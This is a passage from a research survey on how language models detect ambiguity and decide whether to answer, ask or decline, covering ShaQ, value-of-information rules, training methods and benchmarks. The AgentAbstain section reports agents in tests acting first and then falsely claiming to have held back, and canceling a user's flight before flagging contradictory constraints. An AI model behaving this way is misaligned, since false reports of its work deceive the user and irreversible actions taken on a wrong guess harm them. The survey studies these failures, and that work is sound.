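v(A) = H(Y|x) − E[H(Y|x, C_A)],

where x is the prompt, Y the answer and C_A the clarifications of those spans. The Shapley value of span k, out of n spans, is

φ_k = Σ [|A|! (n − |A| − 1)! / n!] × [v(A ∪ {k}) − v(A)],

summed over every set A that does not contain k. The factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the spans in A come before k. With two spans, this becomes

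φ₁ = ½ v({1}) + ½ [v({1, 2}) − v({2})].

In one of the paper's examples, "the man in the suit" walks into "the bank", and the question is whether he wanted to deposit money. The man could be a customer or a robber, and the bank could be a financial institution or a riverbank. Suppose all four combinations are equally likely and the answer is "Yes" only for a customer at a financial institution.

| Spans clarified | Average entropy left (nats) | Payoff |
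|---|---|---|
| None | 0.562 | 0 |
| "the man in the suit" | 0.347 | 0.216 |
| "the bank" | 0.347 | 0.216 |
| Both | 0 | 0.562 |

The Shapley value of each span is ½ × 0.216 + ½ × (0.562 − 0.216) = 0.281, and the two values add up to the full 0.562. A simpler method, leave-one-out, measures how much uncertainty is removed by clarifying each span after all the others have been clarified. This gives 0.347 for each span, or 0.693 in total, which is more than the 0.562 that could be removed.

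In this example, learning that the man is a robber should make a riverbank unlikely, but ShaQ writes clarifications for each span separately and weights every combination equally, including a robber at a riverbank. Because ShaQ treats the spans as independent, clarifying one can never reduce what another adds, so the method cannot represent spans that partly clarify each other. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that readings may depend on one another and suggest filtering out inconsistent combinations.

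ShaQ uses a language model to mark the ambiguous spans, write up to three clarifications for each, answer the prompt five times under every combination of clarifications, and group the answers by meaning. If a detail such as a year is missing, the place where it belongs counts as a span. With three clarifications per span, the model writes 15 answers for a prompt with one span, 45 for two and 135 for three. The main AmbigQA experiments with GPT-4, including the comparison methods, took about 20,200 requests and 25 minutes.

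### How well ShaQ detects and locates ambiguity

The table compares how well ShaQ and input clarification ensembling tell ambiguous inputs from clear ones, measured by AUROC. In AmbiEnt, the task is to judge whether the first sentence of a pair supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. A pair is ambiguous if different readings lead to different judgments. The test used 150 pairs.

| Test set | Answering model | Input clarification ensembling | ShaQ |
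|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | GPT-4 | 0.607 | 0.658 |
| AmbigQA | GPT-5.4 mini | 0.646 | 0.636 |
| AmbigQA | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.634 | 0.642 |
| AmbigQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.648 |
| AmbiEnt | GPT-5.4 mini | 0.554 | 0.777 |
| AmbiEnt | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.507 | 0.720 |
| AmbiEnt | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.513 | 0.765 |

ShaQ has a large advantage on AmbiEnt and little or none on AmbigQA with the newer models. The advantage must come from how ShaQ produces clarifications rather than from the Shapley formula, because the spans' values add up to the mutual information between answer and clarifications, which input clarification ensembling also measures. The first step, in which the model marks spans, may matter most, since a prompt with no marked spans scores zero.

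The leave-one-out scores did far worse, with an AUROC of 0.504 on AmbigQA with GPT-4. But when a prompt has only one ambiguous span, leave-one-out and the Shapley value are equal by definition. Much of the gap may therefore come from how the researchers estimated the two scores rather than how each score divides the uncertainty.

It is harder to judge whether ShaQ finds the right words, because neither dataset marks which words are ambiguous. Lee and colleagues tested this indirectly by having a language model play a user who rewrites ambiguous AmbigQA questions. When the model was given ShaQ's score for each span, it changed 5.5 words on average and reduced the entropy of the answers by 0.039, compared with 6.5 words and 0.033 when it was given only the question's semantic entropy. The difference in entropy is tiny, and the smaller number of edits is unsurprising because only ShaQ's scores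 indicate where to edit. The test also didn't check whether the rewritten question matched what a real user had meant.

The researchers also applied ShaQ to MediTOD, a collection of 213 staged interviews between doctors and patients. GPT-4.1 examined each remark using only the conversation up to that point. In one interview, ShaQ flagged "pretty dark" in a description of phlegm, and the doctor's next question was whether there was blood in it. In another, it flagged a remark that a fever was first noted "yesterday", and the next turn revealed that the fever had lasted several days. These examples are encouraging, but the researchers selected them. They didn't report how often ShaQ missed ambiguities or raised false alarms, and frequent false alarms would make it of little use to doctors.

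### Diagnosing the source from a set of answers

*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* has one model answer the original prompt ten times, without rewording it. If the entropy of the answers exceeds 0.89, OpenAI's o1-mini, an older reasoning model, compares them and judges whether the uncertainty comes from an unclear question, missing knowledge, or both. The prompt to o1-mini attributes the answers to a fictional person called Tom, because earlier research suggested that models judge other people's answers more reliably than their own.

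For "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?", some answers named Robert Borden and noted that he served until July, while others named Arthur Meighen and noted that he took office that month. These answers agree on the facts and differ only in how they interpret "in 1920". By contrast, ten answers to "Who played Tony in *Only Fools and Horses*?" named five actors and gave the character conflicting surnames and roles. The second model attributed this disagreement to both the question and a lack of knowledge.

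Tomov and colleagues' proof doesn't rule out this approach, because the second model uses the content of the answers as well as their frequency. The extra detail in the answers matters because, with surnames alone, an even split between Borden and Meighen could also come from a guess between two names the first model had only partly learned, and the second model would need its own information about the change of office.

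The paper tests the diagnoses by clarifying each question and measuring how much the entropy falls, because it has no correct labels to compare them with. This test assumes that clarification should help most when the question was unclear.

| Questions | Answering model | Labelled unclear | Labelled both | Labelled missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Llama 3 8B | 37.1% | 28.1% | 24.3% |
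| AmbigQA | GPT-3.5 | 42.1% | 32.3% | 30.2% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | Llama 3 8B | 67.1% | 53.8% | 51.7% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | GPT-3.5 | 27.7% | 23.8% | 23.7% |

The order is as expected in every row, and it stayed the same when Llama 3 8B diagnosed its own answers. But clarification also reduced the entropy by 24% to 52% when the uncertainty was attributed to missing knowledge. Some of those labels may be wrong, or the clarifications may have supplied facts as well as selecting a reading, since the instructions for writing them allowed "explanations grounded in real-world facts". The labels therefore contain some information about the source of the uncertainty, but the test doesn't measure how often they are correct.

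When the diagnosis includes missing knowledge, the second model also identifies the missing concept so the system can look it up. On physics problems where GPT-4o was uncertain, adding a retrieved passage raised its accuracy from 29.6% to 72.2%. Llama 3 8B improved only from 28.3% to 34.8%. The paper doesn't compare these passages with ones retrieved by searching for the question itself, so it is unclear how much the diagnosis contributed.

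### What each method needs and what it tells the user

The table compares the cost for one question, leaving out the calls that group answers by meaning.

| Method | Model calls | Access to the model | Labels or examples | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPUQ | About 6 answers, plus paraphrasing | Text only | 30 questions with known answers, to choose settings | Nothing specific; it shows how far to trust the answer |
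| Chen and colleagues | 5 answers, plus one per edited question | Text only, or internal signals | None for the score | The question, without saying which part |
| Taparia and colleagues | 15 answers, plus paraphrasing | Weights and token probabilities | Training questions for the five copies | The question, the model's knowledge or the sampling settings |
| ShaQ | 15, 45 or 135 answers for one, two or three spans, plus finding and clarifying them | Text only | A few handwritten examples in the prompts | Particular words, or a missing detail |
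| *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* | 10 answers and one or two diagnoses | Text only | None | The question, or a named gap in knowledge |

For a developer who already samples ten answers, the diagnosis takes little extra computation and gives more specific advice than a score. ShaQ takes more computation, which is worthwhile mainly when the user needs to know which phrase to change, as with a long prompt. Like other methods that clarify the prompt, ShaQ can also reveal ambiguity when a model always gives the same answer, such as the cinema date for the *Harry Potter* film. The diagnosis can't detect ambiguity in that case because it needs answers that differ, and paraphrases that keep both readings open may not produce any.

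## Answering, asking or declining

A system that detects an ambiguity still has to decide how to respond. Suppose a user asks when the *Harry Potter* film came out, and the model assigns a 60% probability to the user wanting the cinema release date and 40% to the premiere date. The model could give one date, give both, ask which the user means, or decline to answer. The best choice depends on how much a right answer is worth and how much trouble each reply causes the user.

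### When a question is worth asking

Let a right answer be worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and let c be the amount subtracted for making the user read and answer a question. If the model has both dates right, giving the cinema date without asking is worth 0.6 on average. Asking which date the user means is worth 1 − c, because the model then always gives the right one. Asking is therefore better if c is below 0.4.

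Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, state the general rule, using a concept that decision theorists developed in the 1960s. If b(θ) is the probability that the user means θ, and U(θ, a) is the value of reply a to a user who means θ, the best immediate reply is worth

V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a).

The value of asking question q is the expected improvement in this number,

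VoI(q) = Σ p(y) V(b_y) − V(b),

where y is a possible answer from the user, p(y) is its probability, and b_y is the model's updated belief after hearing it. The model asks if VoI(q) is greater than c. For the film, V(b) is 0.6 and rises to 1 whichever date the user wants, so the question is worth 0.4.

A clarifying question can remove a lot of uncertainty without improving the answer. If the film had premiered and opened in cinemas on the same day, the uncertainty about which event the user meant would still be 0.67 nats, but one date would be right for both. Asking also would not help if the model had only the cinema date and no way to look up the premiere date.

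Higher stakes justify more questions. If a right answer is worth 10, the model should ask whenever c is below 4. If a right answer is worth 1 but a wrong one is harmful enough to be worth −4, guessing is worth 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, while declining is worth 0. The model should then ask if c is below 1 and otherwise decline.

Dong and colleagues tested the rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. It matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives by hand. One alternative asks questions until the model's confidence passes a threshold, and that threshold needs retuning whenever the task or the penalty for asking a question changes. The rule needs no such retuning, but someone has to supply U and c. The researchers valued a correct diagnosis ten times as highly as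 a correctly guessed animal, but users don't give a chatbot such numbers in ordinary conversation.

The rule also looks only one question ahead. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that a question of little value in itself can make a later question useful. For example, learning that a trip is for work may not change which flight is best, but it gives a booking assistant a reason to ask about the employer's travel policy next.

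### Giving every answer, or stating the assumption

Suppose each extra word reduces a reply's value to the user by 0.01. Adding the premiere date takes ten words, so giving both dates is worth 0.9, and asking is better only if c is below 0.1. But if each reading needed a 300-word reply, including the second would subtract 3, more than a right answer is worth, and the choice would again be between guessing and asking.

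In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to make this choice. They scored each conversation by its accuracy, from 0 to 100, minus a penalty for each clarifying question and for each word of the final answer. The prompt stated both penalties, so the best behavior varied between prompts. The table shows how often three models asked a question on AmbigQA as the penalty for asking rose.

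| Model | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 23.6% | 34.2% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 33.9% | 29.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained | 54.8% | 42.7% | 18.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked clarifying questions twice as often when asking carried a high penalty as when it carried none. Gemini 3 Flash adjusted in the right direction but listed several answers too often, regardless of the penalty per word. The much smaller Gemma model adjusted best after training, though it also asked for clarification on about 26% of the clear questions.

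The model can also answer one reading and state which one it chose, as in "It opened in US cinemas on 16 November 2001." A user who wanted the premiere can then reply with a correction. If having to make a correction lowers the value of the exchange by d, this approach has an average value of 1 − 0.4d, because only 40% of users need to make one. Asking has a value of 1 − c, because every user has to answer the question. If c and d are equal, stating the assumption is always better.

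Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, designed a method called REVOIR that accounts for users' corrections. It has a language model propose what the user might mean, simulates how the user would reply to a question or an answer, and then asks or answers, whichever is worth more. When the researchers let simulated users correct wrong answers, REVOIR was the only method they compared that needed fewer questions and corrections in total. The other methods asked more questions than before.

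This result depends on users noticing when the model has misread their prompts. The simulated users knew what they meant and checked every answer against it. A real user who sees only "16 November 2001" cannot tell which event the date belongs to, so the answer has to include the assumption behind it. Corrections also come too late if the model has already done something irreversible.

When the first answer was final, REVOIR gave more accurate answers than ordinary prompting. Methods that ask questions to reduce uncertainty were almost as accurate as REVOIR, but with GPT-5.4 mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In a simulated kitchen, where an assistant had to discover a user's preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of them. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Always asking did about 6 points worse than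 REVOIR.

### Models label questions ambiguous but rarely ask

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie gave ten models 1,000 AmbigQA questions, 575 of them ambiguous. In one test the models had to classify each question as ambiguous or not, and in another they had to answer it. The table covers six of the models.

| Model | Ambiguous questions labelled ambiguous | Clear questions labelled ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
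|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

Su and Cardie found that eight of the ten models recognized 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions, but none asked for clarification on more than 5% of them. Most answered over 95% of the time. They conclude that models can detect ambiguity in a question but don't indicate it in their responses.

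The second column makes the models' ability to recognize ambiguity look weaker. Qwen 2.5 14B called 70% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 68% of the clear ones, so its labels barely distinguished the two groups. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate of the ten, averaging 62% across the two groups, where guessing would give 50%. Errors in AmbigQA's labels probably lower these figures somewhat. Even so, the gap between recognizing ambiguity and asking about it is smaller than the first column suggests, because models that asked whenever they suspected ambiguity would often ask users to clarify questions that were already clear.

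Adding retrieved Wikipedia passages made the models ask for clarification even less often. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate fell from 4.9% to 2.4% on ambiguous questions and from 5.4% to 0.5% on clear ones. With the passages, it asked more often on ambiguous questions than on clear ones, perhaps because some of its earlier requests came from missing knowledge that the passages supplied.

Su and Cardie's prompt told the models to answer directly, which discourages asking. But when Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, gave six models just the question, the models still asked for clarification or declined on only 3% of AmbigQA questions. Berant and colleagues got much higher rates for Gemini with a prompt that presented a clarifying question as one of three possible actions. The rate therefore seems to depend more on which actions the prompt offers than on how ambiguous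 the question is.

The models Su and Cardie tested are all old now, but newer ones have the same tendency. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let GPT-5.4 mini, a 2026 model, reason about each question and then choose whether to ask or answer. It rarely asked, and almost never did when they set its reasoning effort above "low". The researchers found similar trends in other reasoning models and suggest that these models use the extra reasoning to improve the answer rather than to consider whether they need more information.

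### Training rewards or users' preferences

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that models assume one reading instead of asking because of how developers collect human preferences. Raters usually compare two replies without seeing how the conversation continues. A complete answer that assumes one reading can then look better than a question, which helps only after the user replies. Su and Cardie also blame training that rewards models for answering but not for expressing uncertainty.

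Changing the reward can change how openly a model expresses doubt. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model to write a marker whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable. A right answer scored 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer scored −2 without it and 0 with it. If p is the chance of being right, the average score is 7p − 2 without the marker and 3.5p with it, so using the marker scores higher when p is below 0.57. After training, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59% across six sets of factual questions. However, the experiment concerned doubts about facts, and it does not show that past training caused the silence about ambiguity.

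Alternatively, raters may prefer direct answers because users do. For a question about a film's release date, a wrong guess wastes a few seconds of the user's time, and by the calculation above, an answer that states its assumption is the better choice. Berant and colleagues note that some users dislike long replies while others dislike extra turns, and that a driver using a voice assistant may prefer a question to a spoken list.

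Both explanations are probably partly true, and ratings of single replies can't tell them apart. Raters may choose the direct answer because it is good enough, or because they rate it before its mistake causes problems. To separate the two explanations, a study would need real users who ask their own questions and rate the conversation after it ends. The studies of clarifying questions in this section use simulated users or no users at all.

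### Prompting and training models to clarify

In 2022, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced CLAM, an early method that relied on prompting alone. The model first judged whether a question was ambiguous, then answered the clear questions and asked the user to clarify the ambiguous ones. Such methods are limited by how well the model judges ambiguity, and Su and Cardie's figures show that later models still did this poorly.

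Zhang and colleagues instead train the model on how conversations turn out. For each question, a model writes six clarifying questions and one direct answer. Each annotated answer is assigned to a simulated user who wants that answer. The simulated users reply to each clarifying question, and the model then gives its final answer. Each clarifying question or direct answer is scored by the share of users who receive the answer they wanted. If a question has two readings, a direct answer scores 0.5, while a good clarifying question can score 1. For a clear question both can score 1, and the direct answer wins ties, so the model learns not to ask needlessly.

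They compared this with ranking the clarifying questions by a reward model trained on ordinary single-reply preferences. Their method raised F1 on AmbigQA by 4.4 to 5.6 points for three small models from 2023 and 2024, all of which always asked a question. A Llama 2 7B model trained to choose between asking and answering was barely better than chance at asking about the ambiguous questions (53.7% against 52.1%).

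Some of the benefit of asking did not come from resolving ambiguity. On clear questions, Llama 3 8B scored 31.2 when it answered directly and 42.9 when it asked first. The simulated user knew the right answer. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that contained it, but the remaining replies could still narrow down the possibilities. Real users who don't know the answer can't give such hints, so the gains in practice may be smaller.

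*Learning to Clarify* (2024) describes a related method called ACT, in which a model learns by comparing good and bad conversations. The model writes a reply, and a classifier determines whether it is a question or an answer. If the model asked when it should have answered, or answered when it should have asked, the reply becomes a bad example. Otherwise, a simulated user continues the conversation until the model answers, and the outcome decides whether the whole exchange counts as a good or bad example, so a well-timed question isn't rewarded if it doesn't help.

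### Showing the model its own answers

Baan and colleagues' method, belief-augmented generation, needs no training. The model answers the question ten times, then receives its answers in a new prompt and chooses what to do. The guidance in the prompt is to answer if they mostly agree, ask for clarification if they reflect different readings of the question, and decline if they contradict each other on facts. If the model asks for clarification, it can repeat the process after the user replies.

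On AmbigQA, each model's best version of the prompt raised accuracy by an average of 18.5 points over ordinary answering. This figure excludes questions the model declined, so part of the gain comes from skipping hard questions. Declining accounted for most of the improvement in the two Qwen3 models. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, asking, answering and declining contributed more evenly, and accuracy rose from 59.1% to 69.8%.

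The models were good at detecting that they were unsure. Ordinary answers from Qwen3 14B were right on 68.5% of the questions it chose to answer, 16.5% of those it asked about and 12.2% of those it declined. The models were much worse at identifying why they were unsure. The next table shows what share of the questions each model asked about were ambiguous, compared with 58.5% across the whole test set.

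| Model | Instructions only | With its ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 53.5% | 55.1% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 53.8% | 56.4% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 58.1% | 55.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 64.1% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 69.0% | 61.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.7% | 63.9% |

Four of the six models did no better than picking questions at random when the prompt included their own answers. The three strongest at this task became less selective than with the instructions alone. One version of the prompt has the model look for an interpretation behind each group of answers, and Baan and colleagues found that models can almost always invent one. For instance, a model that had named several actors for one role made up film adaptations to explain the disagreement, which would leave the user to choose between films that don't exist.

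### Training a model to list the readings

In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata train a model to list each interpretation of a request with its answer, which avoids the extra turn that a clarifying question needs. The reward is the share of valid answers that the model finds if the question is ambiguous, and the share of the model's answers that are right if the question is clear. The model therefore earns 0.5 if it finds only one of two valid answers to an ambiguous question, or if it adds one wrong answer to the right answer for a clear question.

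After training, the 4-billion-parameter model gave every valid answer for 61.0% of ambiguous questions about a text passage, up from 45.5%. For requests that it had to turn into database queries, the share rose from 3.8% to 74.1%. Human judges found that about 90% of the interpretations it listed matched the answers beside them.

The penalty for spurious readings worked less well. On clear questions about a passage, 40.7% of the trained model's answers were right, compared with 40.6% before training. A user with a clear question would therefore often have to pick the right answer from a list. The training data contained three ambiguous examples for every clear one, which may have taught the model to list too many answers. Saparina and Lapata consider listing too many better than silently choosing the wrong reading, especially where safety matters.

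On the passage questions, their model's answers scored 83.0 for similarity to the reference answers, compared with 75.1 for ACT's. They take this as a sign that listing the readings can work better than asking. But ACT used an older model, Zephyr 7B, so some or all of the gap may come from the model rather than the strategy.

### Unanswerable questions and unclear tasks for agents

Sometimes declining is the only sensible reply. Kirichenko and colleagues' AbstentionBench has about 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly, including underspecified ones and ones with false premises. Larger models were hardly better at declining than smaller ones, and training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. The models in that 2025 test are no longer current, but GPT-5.4 mini similarly asks fewer questions when it reasons more.

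The problem is more serious for agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, because they can act on a wrong guess. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. Each pair has a sound task and a copy with one change that should make the agent stop, such as a missing detail in the instruction. An agent passes a pair only if it carries out the sound task and either declines the altered one or asks for clarification. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that decides at random whether to act scores at most 25%.

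Three of the eight categories involve faulty instructions. The table gives the share of pairs passed.

| Model | Missing detail | Ambiguous action | Conflicting constraints | All eight categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 33.3% | 63.5% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.3% | 50.0% | 68.6% | 59.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.9% | 36.7% | 40.6% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 33.3% | 40.6% | 52.5% |
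| GPT-5.4 | 51.4% | 50.0% | 18.8% | 48.7% |
| GLM-5 | 49.1% | 53.3% | 25.1% | 47.8% |

No model passed more than 53.3% of the pairs with an ambiguous action. Each category has only 30 to 39 pairs, so differences of 10 points between models may be due to chance, but the low scores overall are less likely to be. Across all categories, the models handled 80.6% of the sound tasks correctly but only 59.1% of the altered ones. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better on the altered tasks than on the sound ones.

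The value-of-asking rule implies that an agent should be more cautious when its action would change something, because a mistake does more harm. The models were no more cautious in these cases, stopping correctly on 58.5% of the altered tasks that involved changing data and 61.8% of those that only required a report.

In about 20% of the runs where they should have stopped, the agents went ahead without objecting. In another 18%, they held back from the harmful action but didn't tell the user that anything was wrong. The rarest failure, at 2.6%, was to act first and then claim to have held back. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a user wants to cancel a flight and rebook under contradictory constraints. Seven models canceled the flight before pointing out the contradiction, which left the user without a flight.

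The benchmark counts a refusal and a clarifying question as equally acceptable, so it measures whether agents stop when they should, but not whether they ask for the detail they need to continue.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's and Anthropic's published guidelines both leave the decision to the model's judgment. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) tells a model unsure of the user's intent to give a robust answer or a safe guess if it can, stating its assumptions and asking clarifying questions as appropriate. This favors answering first, as does the calculation for the film question.

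Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells Claude to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. For long tasks that Claude does on its own, where waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, it suggests continuing with other work or making choices that are easy to reverse. It makes an exception for destructive actions, where pausing for confirmation just beforehand is most likely to be worth the delay. An agent that followed this advice would confirm the rebooking instructions before canceling the flight.
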